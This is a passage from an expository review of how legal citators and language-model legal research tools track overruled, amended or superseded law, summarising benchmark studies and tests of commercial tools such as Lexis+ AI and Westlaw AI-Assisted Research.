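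The most serious errors involved cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Hellyer's sample included four such cases. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one citator mislabelled three. Jotwell's review adds that one wrong label can lead to errors in other citing relationships.

Kirschenfeld's earlier study was smaller and looked only at the wording of labels. From 116 cases with yellow flags, he took the 31 for which Shepard's and KeyCite picked the same later opinion as the most negative. The labels matched, or nearly matched, in 14. For the remaining 17, he judged Shepard's label accurate in 11 and KeyCite's in 9. KeyCite did not define its labels, so Kirschenfeld had to write definitions before judging their accuracy. Both figures also leave out the 14 easier cases, so neither is an overall accuracy rate.

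More recent comparisons come from companies with a product to sell. For its *Shepard's Comparison Study* (2026), LexisNexis ran one search on Westlaw in June 2026, for "admissibility of evidence", and compared the two citators' signals on 1,000 of the cases. Shepard's gave some signal to 98.7% of them, while KeyCite left 77.3% without a flag. LexisNexis reports that the two citators had similar rates of identifying cases that are no longer good law, but they may have identified different cases, so similar rates do not show that they agree.

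Filevine, a legal software company that launched a rival citator in 2026, compared Westlaw and Lexis on a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Its product manager found 28 negative treatments in published opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. If the overlap is the share of all the opinions found that appeared in both lists, the lists had 12 of 29 opinions in common. Lexis would then have found only one that Westlaw lacked, so most of the disagreement would come from Lexis listing fewer. One case is too few to rank the products.

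### Overrulings that no court announces

Citators have always had difficulty with decisions that overrule a case without mentioning it, or without using the word "overrule". Samuel Linn, who published an index of Pennsylvania cases in 1857, called a case overruled only if the court had used that term. He knew that later decisions had in effect overruled many others, but thought his rule was less likely to mislead. Shepard's adopted a similar policy. Ogden wrote in 1993 that, as a result, Shepard's still did not mark *Plessy v. Ferguson* as overruled, almost forty years after *Brown v. Board of Education* rejected segregation in schools.

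Shepard's now uses the label "abrogated" when a later case effectively, but not explicitly, overrules or departs from an earlier one, according to LexisNexis' *Shepards Editorial Phrases Alphabetical List*. An editor still has to notice that this has happened, often with help from a court that points it out.

*Brandenburger v. Thompson*, a 1974 Ninth Circuit decision, shows how such help can go wrong. It allowed some people who sued in the public interest to recover their legal costs. The Supreme Court rejected the theory behind that decision in another case in 1975, and a federal district court in Ohio then listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions affected. KeyCite recorded that the Ohio court "disagreed with" *Brandenburger*. Such a disagreement would matter little, because a district court in Ohio has no power over the Ninth Circuit. Kirschenfeld considers Shepard's label, "questioned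 by", the accurate one because the Ohio court was reporting the Supreme Court's rejection of the theory.

A case can also be at risk because it relies on an overruled one. Suppose that in 2018 a Fourth Circuit panel allowed a driver's appeal solely because of the 2015 rule on mobile homes. The 2023 opinion overrules the 2015 one but never mentions the 2018 decision, so a list of documents citing the 2018 decision would omit the 2023 opinion, the most important threat to it. KeyCite has a warning for this, called Overruling Risk, which traces the 2018 decision back to the 2015 opinion and then forward to the 2023 one. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* explains that brackets also mark the paragraphs most at risk.

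The word "risk" is appropriate because the 2018 decision might survive if the panel had given a second, independent reason for its ruling. To issue the warning, a person or software must establish that the later case cited the earlier one for the proposition that the court overruled.

Filevine's citator tries to find conflicts between opinions even when no chain of citations connects them. A lawyer highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software follows citations and searches for opinions with similar reasoning. Language models then read the opinions it finds and describe any conflict. Legal Tech Monitor gives the example of decisions from 1985 and 2005 that contradict each other but never cite each other, which a citator based only on citations would miss.

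Similarity is useful here because it only picks out opinions for a model to read. But most opinions on the same subject do not conflict, and even a conflict may not affect a case's force. If the 1985 decision came from the Ninth Circuit and the 2005 one from the Second, each could still bind the lower courts in its own circuit. Filevine's product manager confirmed that a lawyer who checks only the passage containing one holding might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another. The company's chief executive thought that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but the company had not tested this.

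### Software that classifies treatments

The simplest automatic method is to search for set phrases. Bad Law Bot originally searched opinions for the standard phrases American lawyers use to describe a case's later history, such as "overruled by". By 2013 it had identified 44,624 cases as negative. Fastcase's staff checked 3,800 of these in KeyCite and found red flags on 3,465, or 91%. That is a strong result for such a basic program, but the check did not measure how many overrulings it missed.

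In the overruling task in LegalBench, a 2023 collection of legal tests for language models, the model reads one sentence from an opinion and answers whether it overrules an earlier case. Most sentences that do so contain a word like "overrule", so a model can succeed largely by matching phrases, without working out which case has lost its force, on what issue, or for whom.

Demir and Canbaz (2026) set a harder test in *Validate Your Authority*. They took Hellyer's case relationships, left out those he had marked as ambiguous, and found the text of the later opinion for 239 of the rest in CourtListener, a free collection of American case law. Models had to choose among 16 detailed labels or five broad ones: invalidated, criticized or questioned, limited or distinguished, conflict noted, and neutral. Where Hellyer had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct.

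Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, at 79.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best on the detailed ones, at 67.7%. These results look less impressive given that a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65%, since that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships.

"Invalidated" is the important category for someone checking whether a case is good law. Gemini found 21 of the 30 relationships in that category and wrongly added four others. On the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini identified two of the six relationships that Hellyer had labelled "overruled" and neither of the two labelled "reversed".

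Demir and Canbaz argue, rightly, that accuracy alone is a poor measure because some mistakes are worse than others. They put the five broad labels on a scale from 1 for neutral to 5 for invalidated and measured how far each answer was from the correct label. Calling an invalidated case neutral is an error of four, while calling it criticized is an error of one. Gemini's average error was 0.39 across all 239 answers. It got about 50 wrong, so those answers were off by nearly two steps on average. A count of invalidated cases that the model called neutral would be more useful to a lawyer, because an average can be low despite a few disastrous errors.

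Some of the model's mistakes are debatable. For example, one court said the rule in *In re Matthews* produced "unintended and inequitable results" and refused to apply it. The model chose "criticized", but the accepted label was "not followed". The model misread another opinion, concluding that the court had narrowed *Kail v. Heckler* when it had only corrected a party's overbroad reading of that case.

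Gemini's error rate of 21% is not directly comparable with the rates of 33% and 38% that Hellyer found for Shepard's and KeyCite, because the models received each pair of cases ready-made, whereas a citator has to find the few negative treatments among many ordinary citations. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the models read the full opinion or only the paragraphs discussing the earlier case. Both winning models date from 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so the scores are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

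Companies are building new citators without waiting for better evidence. In 2024 vLex and Paxton AI both released one, as LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reported, and Descrybe and Midpage have also tried to build them. Filevine's chief executive describes its citator as at least as good as Shepard's and KeyCite. But the evaluation the company shared with Legal Tech Monitor covered a companion tool that checks briefs for invented or misused citations, so it does not show how many overrulings the citator finds. The citator also currently covers only case law, which means it could miss a statute that has displaced a court's ruling.

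### Status records outside case law

Tracking a document's status is often simpler in other fields, because whoever changes the status also announces which document has changed. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that names the paper. Crossmark, a service from the publishers' organisation Crossref, puts a button on articles that readers can click to check for corrections and retractions. The button works even in copies downloaded before the retraction, because it looks up the current record. However, it shows a change only if the publisher has reported it, and readers of a copy without the button get no warning.

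Crossmark doesn't classify what later researchers thought of a paper, so a study that three later teams have failed to reproduce may have a clean record. Kirschenfeld noted in 2016 that medical indexes did not judge negative treatment the way legal citators do. Crossmark also has no equivalent of KeyCite's Overruling Risk for cases, so it doesn't flag papers that relied on a retracted one.

Internet standards have a stricter system. The text of a published standard, or RFC, never changes, but a public index lists the documents that have replaced or amended it under "Obsoleted by" and "Updated by". Six RFCs replaced RFC 2616, the 1999 standard for the web's HTTP protocol, in 2014, and newer ones replaced all six in 2022, so a reader who follows only one link reaches another obsolete document. "Updated by" also doesn't show which parts of the old standard have changed, much as a red flag doesn't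 show which of a case's several holdings is affected. The links also have to be complete, because when a record wrongly listed an old standard as in force, models in Shah and colleagues' test missed errors they would otherwise have caught.

For legislation, editors can instead produce a consolidated version, applying each amendment to the original statute so that readers can see the amended text. The UK's official site, legislation.gov.uk, offers many statutes both as Parliament enacted them and as they stood on later dates, and lists amendments that its editors have not yet applied. The EU also publishes consolidated texts, but they have no legal force, so a lawyer who finds a discrepancy has to consult the original acts.

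Consolidation works well for amendments and repeals because these change a law's wording, but a court ruling can change what a law permits without changing its wording. Even a perfectly consolidated Brazilian constitution would not show the rulings that changed the effect of its presumption-of-innocence clause, so a reader would also need a record of how the courts had treated the clause.

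## How language models treat the status of the sources they are given

Suppose the search works, and the employee's question about hotels brings back the £140 sentence, the £110 line and the notice that the 2025 policy replaces all earlier ones. The language model still has to use these passages correctly, which can take three different abilities:

- *Reading a statement of supersession.* The model has to understand that the notice takes force away from the 2023 policy.
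- *Applying a hierarchy of sources.* It has to work out which source governs the question under the rules of the field. The 2023 policy still governs a trip in 2024, and a newsletter overrides neither policy.
- *Noticing that status is unknown.* If the prompt contains only the £140 sentence, nothing in it shows whether that limit is still in force, and a careful answer would mention this.

### Reading that a court has overruled a case

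Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested the first of these abilities on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court decisions. In each pair, the later opinion explicitly overrules one or more earlier cases. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion, including any concurrences and dissents, and set three tasks:

- Name every case that the opinion overruled.
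- Answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to the question of whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The right answer is always "true".
- Answer the same question with the two cases swapped. The right answer is always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the swapped claim |
|---|---|---|---|
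| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

Poor retrieval cannot explain these errors, because the models received the text containing the overruling. But the opinions are long, with a median of 17,607 words, and the naming task was scored strictly. For example, a model got no credit for naming only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Other mistakes were more basic, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham* as the case overruled in *Garland v. Washington* (1914), although *Miles* does not appear in the opinion and was decided in 1925.

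The perfect scores on swapped claims are little evidence that the models read the opinions. A model can reject such a claim by comparing the years of the two cases, and a program that always answered "false" would score 100%. The test also has no pairs in which the later opinion discusses an earlier case and leaves it in force, which is the usual situation in legal research. It therefore cannot measure how often a model would wrongly report that a case is no longer good law.

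Accuracy on the naming task was lower for older overrulings:

| Date of the overruling | Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 65% | 35% |
| 1882–1953 | 65 | 72% | 54% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 75% | 82% |

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley attribute the decline to archaic legal language and older citation styles. The decline is large for GPT-5 but slight for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where two more correct answers among the 17 oldest pairs would have erased it. Memory may also be a cause, because lawyers and journalists have written a great deal about recent overrulings, and a model may know the answer without finding it in the opinion. Changing the case names would help to show whether a model is reading the opinion or remembering the answer.

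### What may explain the lowest scores

Gemini 2.5 Pro named every overruled case for 173 pairs but confirmed the overruling for only 100, so for at least 73 pairs it identified the case without confirming that it was overruled. This looks odd, because naming the overruled case should be harder than confirming the overruling.

Nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes were abstentions. It answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only 5 times, so 95% of its definite answers were right. GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times, so only 76% of its definite answers were right. GPT-5 has the higher score, but a lawyer might prefer Gemini's mistakes, because "unknown" is a reason to read the opinion, while "false" suggests that the old case still stands.

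The prompt may have encouraged abstention, since it offered "unknown" as an answer without setting a confidence threshold. The amount of text may also matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed only 6% of the overrulings here, yet it identified 21 of 30 invalidated cases in the test by Demir and Canbaz. According to their description of the prompts, the model received only the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case and had to choose from five labels that did not include "unknown". The two tests use different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

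The models are unlikely to have scored 1% and 2% on the naming task because they could not read the text. Qwen3 was then among the top three models on a leading test of long documents, and a program that looked for the word "overrule" near a case name would probably score above 2%. The required JSON format may have lowered the scores, or some of the text may not have reached the model. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley did not vary the prompt or the format, so their results cannot establish the cause. All five models date from 2025, and their scores may be a poor guide to how the much stronger models available now would perform.

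### Choosing the version of a law that governs

More recent models have had difficulty deciding which version of a law applies to a dispute. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, using 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but those statutes generally still govern earlier events. A court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016 may therefore have to apply a statute that no longer covers new guarantees. There are exceptions, such as when the new code fills a gap in the old law.

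The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning or the text of the statutes, and had to list the provisions that applied. Their score for each case was:

provisions listed in the right version / all provisions listed by either the court or the model

Suppose a court applied the old versions of two provisions. A model that lists the old version of one, the new version of the other and an irrelevant third provision scores 1/3.

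All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new code and below 0.25 on cases under the old statutes. In 69% to 94% of each model's errors, the model applied the code where an older statute governed. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in early 2026.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the code or the earlier statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules on which law applies when, though there were only 16 such questions. *LexKairos (2026)*, another test of legal reasoning about time, likewise treats knowing when a statute was in force as a separate skill from applying it to a case.

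A short reminder helped a good deal. It told the models to pay attention to when events happened and whether the law was retroactive, but it did not state the rule or give any hint about the particular case. These are the scores on old-law cases at each model's highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13–0.15 | 0.47 |
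| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.03 | 0.39 |

More reasoning without the reminder was much less reliable. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.02 to 0.24 but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it until the prompt raised the question of time. Even then, most scored less than half of the maximum.

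A retrieval system that supplied both versions with their dates might do better than these models did from memory, but someone would still have to decide which date counts. In the guarantee example, the prompt could include the dates of the guarantee, the default, the lawsuit and the judgment, but only the law's own rules determine which date to use in choosing the statute.

### What the wrong version does to an answer

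A model given only one version of a statute will usually reason from that version. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured how much this lowers the quality of answers about Thai law. Their test has 1,670 items taken from court decisions. For each item, models received the facts, the date of the decision and the text of the sections the court relied on, either as they stood on that date or as they stand now. Three other models graded each answer from 0 to 10 using the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination.

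In one case, an insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not list siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. The same model gave the court's answer when given the old text and the opposite answer when given the new one.

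Across 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using the current text of the law lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the law had been amended and by 0.79 points where it had been repealed. Repealed sections had no current text, so those prompts included none. Where the law had not changed, the difference was 0.01 points.

These averages are small partly because many amendments change only the wording. The 331 items of that kind showed no loss, while the 428 items where the rule itself changed lost 0.45 points. Better models also lost more, presumably because they used the text more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law.

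Checking citations would mostly miss this error on amended law, because a model that relies on the new wording of a section still cites the right section number. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that their measure of citation accuracy hardly changed. The situation is also common, since 50.7% of the 156,650 Thai decisions they examined cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed.

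### Old and new passages side by side

When a prompt contains both an outdated passage and the current one, the model can compare them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The prompts gave today's date and the date each passage was last modified, and told the model to prefer the most current information. In this test, unlike in law, the newest passage is always the right one to follow.

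The table compares prompts that each contain three passages, including the current one. In the first pair of columns, the other two passages resemble the question but do not answer it. In the second pair, an outdated passage replaces one of these two. The model expressed uncertainty in the remaining answers.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong |
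|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 4% | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 5% | 67% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 4% | 54% | 20% |

An outdated passage lowered accuracy far more than an irrelevant one, even though its date was in the prompt. The effect of passage order depended on the model. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%. Sorting passages by date to improve one model's accuracy could therefore reduce another's.

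Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both passages correctly, 4% of its answers to the original question were wrong, compared with 73% when it misclassified both. When it classified only the outdated passage correctly, 36% were wrong, so identifying the outdated passage is evidently not enough if the model does not also identify the current one.

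These models date from 2024, and the effect sizes may not hold for current models. The design is still worth repeating with legal sources, where the newer passage is often the wrong one to follow.

### How models weigh who is speaking

An earlier line of research asked what makes a passage convincing to a model. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues examined the passage's relevance and style, but not its source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, set out to fill this gap. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that gave conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product. They then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a government agency or a social media user, and measured:

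preference = probability of an answer with the sources named − its probability without them

If a model gives an answer a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when a government agency supports it and a social media user disagrees, its preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. In general, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

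Repetition could reverse this order. When the social media user's table appeared twice, with the same user named both times, all the models favoured it over the government's. Repeating the table shifted the preference by 30 points on average, while naming two users above a single copy shifted it by only 6, so repeating the text had much more effect than adding a source. Telling the models to judge the sources and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases did not fully restore the original order.

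This could matter for superseded law. A rule that stood for thirty years may appear in dozens of opinions but be overruled in only one. A search could then return four passages that repeat the old rule and one that rejects it. Schuster and colleagues did not test legal texts, so it is unclear how current models would handle such a prompt.

The weight a model gives a source can also depend on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 mostly small models pairs of texts with the same content and different source labels. The models chose papers labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. This is sensible, and resembles the way authority depends on the issue. Less sensibly, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80%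 of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle. Instructions to ignore the source had little effect.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, reached a more pessimistic result. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told each model that a particular news site gave a different figure, and measured how much the model changed its answer. Models that took reliability into account would change their answers more for reliable sites. The correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with popularity was 0.07. GPT-5, the newest model tested, also scored 0.03 for reliability, although it was the best at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

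The findings conflict less than they seem to. Schuster and colleagues presented two very different kinds of source side by side, using facts the models had no prior knowledge of. Ashkinaze and colleagues presented one source at a time, always a news site, and set it against the model's own first answer. Models may respond to the difference between a government agency and an anonymous account but not to finer differences in quality.

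Their test also suggests that models do not use all the information they have about sources. When a model first had to rate the site's reliability, its ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.41, and the size of its moves then correlated with its own ratings at 0.46. This resembles the effect of the reminder in the Chinese cases, where models also did better once the prompt raised the question.

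But models do not always use an explicit statement about a source correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog? (2026)* tested a Gemma and a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, with prompts that gave a predictor's choice and stated its accuracy. Both models shifted towards the predictor's choice even when its stated accuracy was 0%, which is a reason to pick a different option. A developer therefore can't assume that a label such as "overruled" will stop a passage from influencing the answer.

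All of these experiments concern cognitive authority, meaning a source's credibility, rather than its power to bind. A preference for government sources would often lead a model to the right document, since governments issue much of the law. But it cannot help a model choose between a repealed regulation and its replacement, because both come from the government.

### When nothing shows a source's status

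A retracted paper's text may look the same as it did before the retraction, so a model that receives only the text has to rely on its training to recognize the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Without internet access, GPT OSS 120B answered that the article had not been retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. When a model did identify a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong.

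There were only 28 false alarms in a comparison set of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. Because retractions are uncommon, "not retracted" is a good guess about an article chosen at random, but an answer based on that rarity gives no real assurance to a user asking about a particular article. The articles were also prominent, so models probably know even less about obscure retractions.

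Models can also repeat a discredited claim when nobody asks about the paper behind it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models? (2026)* gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B confidently restates a claim that later work invalidated. One example from a small model does not show how common this is.

There seems to be no comparable study of superseded medical guidelines, which may be a harder case than retracted papers in one respect. A retracted paper usually has no successor, but an old guideline and its replacement cover the same condition in similar language. A doctor who gets the old recommended dose has no obvious reason to doubt it.

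Other experiments suggest that models often answer even when the information they need is missing. In the test by Ouyang and colleagues, models tended to express uncertainty when the search had found neither the current nor the outdated passage. When it had found only the outdated one, they frequently gave the outdated answer with confidence. GPT-4o-mini similarly reported that no security patch existed when the release note was missing from its prompt. When Schuster and colleagues offered the option "Can't be answered" for their conflicting tables without sources, only one of the 13 models gave it an average probability above 50%, although nothing in the tables could settle the conflict.

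This is the opposite of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour with the Supreme Court opinions, where it answered "unknown" 131 times although the answer was in the text. A useful test would therefore include questions that the passages answer and questions that they do not, and check whether the model answers the first kind and abstains on the second, rather than only count abstentions.

### Letting the model search for itself

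A model that can search might look up the status it lacks. But unrestricted web search slightly lowered all of GPT-4o's scores in the test by Putta and colleagues, where it had to judge each claim supported, refuted or overruled and cite cases from a fixed list:

| Measure | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Evidence score | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Combined score | 0.185 | 0.169 |

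The evidence score is the share of the right cases that the model cited, or zero if fewer than half of the right cases are among its top five. The combined score gives credit for evidence only when the verdict is also right.

This is weak evidence against search. The difference in verdicts is 13 claims out of 500. A program that always answered "supported" would score 56%, since 280 of the claims are supported, and GPT-4o did little better in either condition. It also lost points for cases outside the list, some of which may have been good authority.

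The result is even weaker evidence about superseded law, because only 43 of the 500 claims are overruled. A model that never labelled a claim as overruled could still get 91% of the test right. The averages combine all three kinds of claim, so they do not show whether search helped GPT-4o notice overrulings, where searching for later cases should help most.

Newer models have done better with a more restricted search. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, on 500 of their Thai cases. With a search tool, 27 scored higher than they did from memory and six scored lower. The best reached 7.78 out of 10. However, the tool returned only provisions in force on the date of the court's decision, so the models did not have to determine which provisions were in force.

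## What tests of commercial legal research tools have found

A search tool can be limited to law in force only if someone keeps a record of which law is in force. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters keep such records in their citators, and both also sell AI tools that answer legal questions. In spring 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools and found that they sometimes presented overruled law as current. The companies have since updated or replaced the products, so the 2024 error rates can't be used to estimate how often today's tools make mistakes. The individual errors are still useful because they show several ways overruled law can end up in an answer even when the company keeps a citator.

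### Three tools and 202 questions

The tools were Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool searched cases, statutes and other primary law, while Ask Practical Law AI searched only guidance written by Thomson Reuters lawyers. For comparison, Magesh and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 without a search tool.

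Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Magesh and colleagues registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they could not select questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

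They also graded every answer by hand. One of three people graded each answer first, and a fourth person, who had only the written instructions, graded a sample of 48 again. The two grades matched 85.4% of the time. Some matches would occur by chance, so Magesh and colleagues also reported Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.77, which is good agreement for a task that involves judging legal sources. This value implies that the graders would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance.

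### Two meanings of "grounded"

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents supplied to the model, even if those documents are inaccurate or irrelevant. Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if its main statements cite sources that support them and apply to the question. If the search returns a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model summarises it faithfully, they call the answer *misgrounded*, though it could count as grounded in the usual sense.

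They graded groundedness only for correct answers, and combined the two grades into three outcomes:

- An *accurate* answer is correct and grounded.
- A *hallucinated* answer is either incorrect or misgrounded.
- An *incomplete* answer is a refusal, or a correct answer that lacks citations for its main statements.

These are possible answers to the London employee who asks about the hotel limit:

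| Answer | Faithful to the cited text? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| £110, citing the 2025 policy | Yes | Accurate |
| £110, citing a policy for contractors that happens to set the same limit | Yes | Hallucinated, because it is misgrounded |
| £140, citing the 2023 policy | Yes | Hallucinated, because it is incorrect |
| £110, with no citation | No text cited | Incomplete |

A test of faithfulness alone would pass the first three answers, including the one that gives the old limit.

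Companies used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim Magesh and colleagues consider true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that by this standard a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, relevant or not, and never hallucinate.

### How often the tools were wrong

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
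|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 (17%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 | 51 | 66 (33%) |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 (17%) |
| GPT-4 without search | 98 | 17 | 87 (43%) |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but Practical Law's 17% rate understates how often its complete answers were wrong, because it gave only 74 of them and 34 were wrong. Graders counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a single false statement, so Westlaw's rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

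Some groups of questions depended directly on the status of a source. The table shows how many of them each system answered accurately:

| Questions about | Number | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How one Supreme Court case treated another | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The law in one circuit where the circuits disagree | 19 | 13 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Law that a court had recently changed | 11 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

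The results on how one case treated another are the most surprising, because citators exist to answer such questions. Magesh and colleagues took these questions from a dataset of entries in Shepard's, a citator published by LexisNexis. Lexis+ AI still answered only 8 of the 20 accurately, so owning the right record evidently does not ensure that a company's AI tool uses it well. Westlaw gave incomplete answers to 13. These groups of questions are too small to give reliable rates, though. Across all 70 questions that depended on jurisdiction or date, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about as often (19%) as on general research (20%), while Westlaw hallucinated somewhat more often (41%) than on general research (34%).

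### How often authority was the problem

Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each hallucination. *Inapplicable authority* means the answer relied on a document from the wrong jurisdiction or court, the wrong statute, or an overruled case. *Naive retrieval* means the search failed to find the best sources. For a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. A *reasoning error* is a misreading of material that may have been suitable. For example, Westlaw's output included the false claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the opinion was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

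| Tool | Naive retrieval | Inapplicable authority | Reasoning error | Inapplicable authority as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 47% | 38% | 28% | 0.17 × 0.38 = 6.5% |
| Westlaw | 20% | 23% | 61% | 0.33 × 0.23 = 7.6% |
| Practical Law | 34% | 34% | 49% | 0.17 × 0.34 = 5.8% |

The first three columns of percentages are shares of each tool's hallucinated answers. Multiplying the inapplicable authority share by the tool's hallucination rate gives an estimate of how often this problem occurred among all answers, which is about 6% to 8%, or 12 to 15 answers per tool. Excluding incomplete answers raises the estimate to about 8% for Lexis+ AI, 10% for Westlaw and 16% for Practical Law.

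Because the causes overlap, perfect checks of authority would not have corrected all of these answers. A poor search may have supplied the model with the inapplicable case. Inapplicable authority is also not always superseded law. In one example from this category, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case on a different subject, tax court deadlines. Magesh and colleagues don't report how many answers relied on overruled cases.

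Some mistakes about authority may also appear under other headings. Westlaw produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do. The Nebraska opinion did not cite the decision. The causes of the errors are also partly guesswork, because Magesh and colleagues could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

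### Overruled law behind valid citations

In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current standard for abortion restrictions, although *Dobbs* had overruled *Casey* two years earlier. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that Shepard's marked with a positive symbol. But the answer relied on the passage in *Reynolds* that describes *Casey*.

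A lawyer who clicked on the citation would have found a genuine opinion, a reassuring symbol and text that matched the answer. Checking the cited opinion's status cannot reveal this error, because the overruled rule came from *Casey*. The lawyer would have to trace the rule to that case and check its status instead.

Practical Law made the same mistake about the undue burden standard, though its sources were better. All three articles it cited discuss the end of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe* in its title. The search had therefore found documents that gave the current law, but the model may not have received the relevant passages.

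In another answer, Lexis+ AI described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled *Arturo D.* The old rule had allowed the police to search parts of a car without a warrant if the driver could not produce identity documents. Bacellar measured failures in which the search misses the superseding document, whereas here the tool cited the right document but reversed its meaning. An opinion that overrules a case usually begins by describing that case, so a passage taken from *Lopez* could easily read like a statement of the old rule.

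Lexis+ AI did much the same with a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land. It reported that the law made this a crime and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that had struck the law down.

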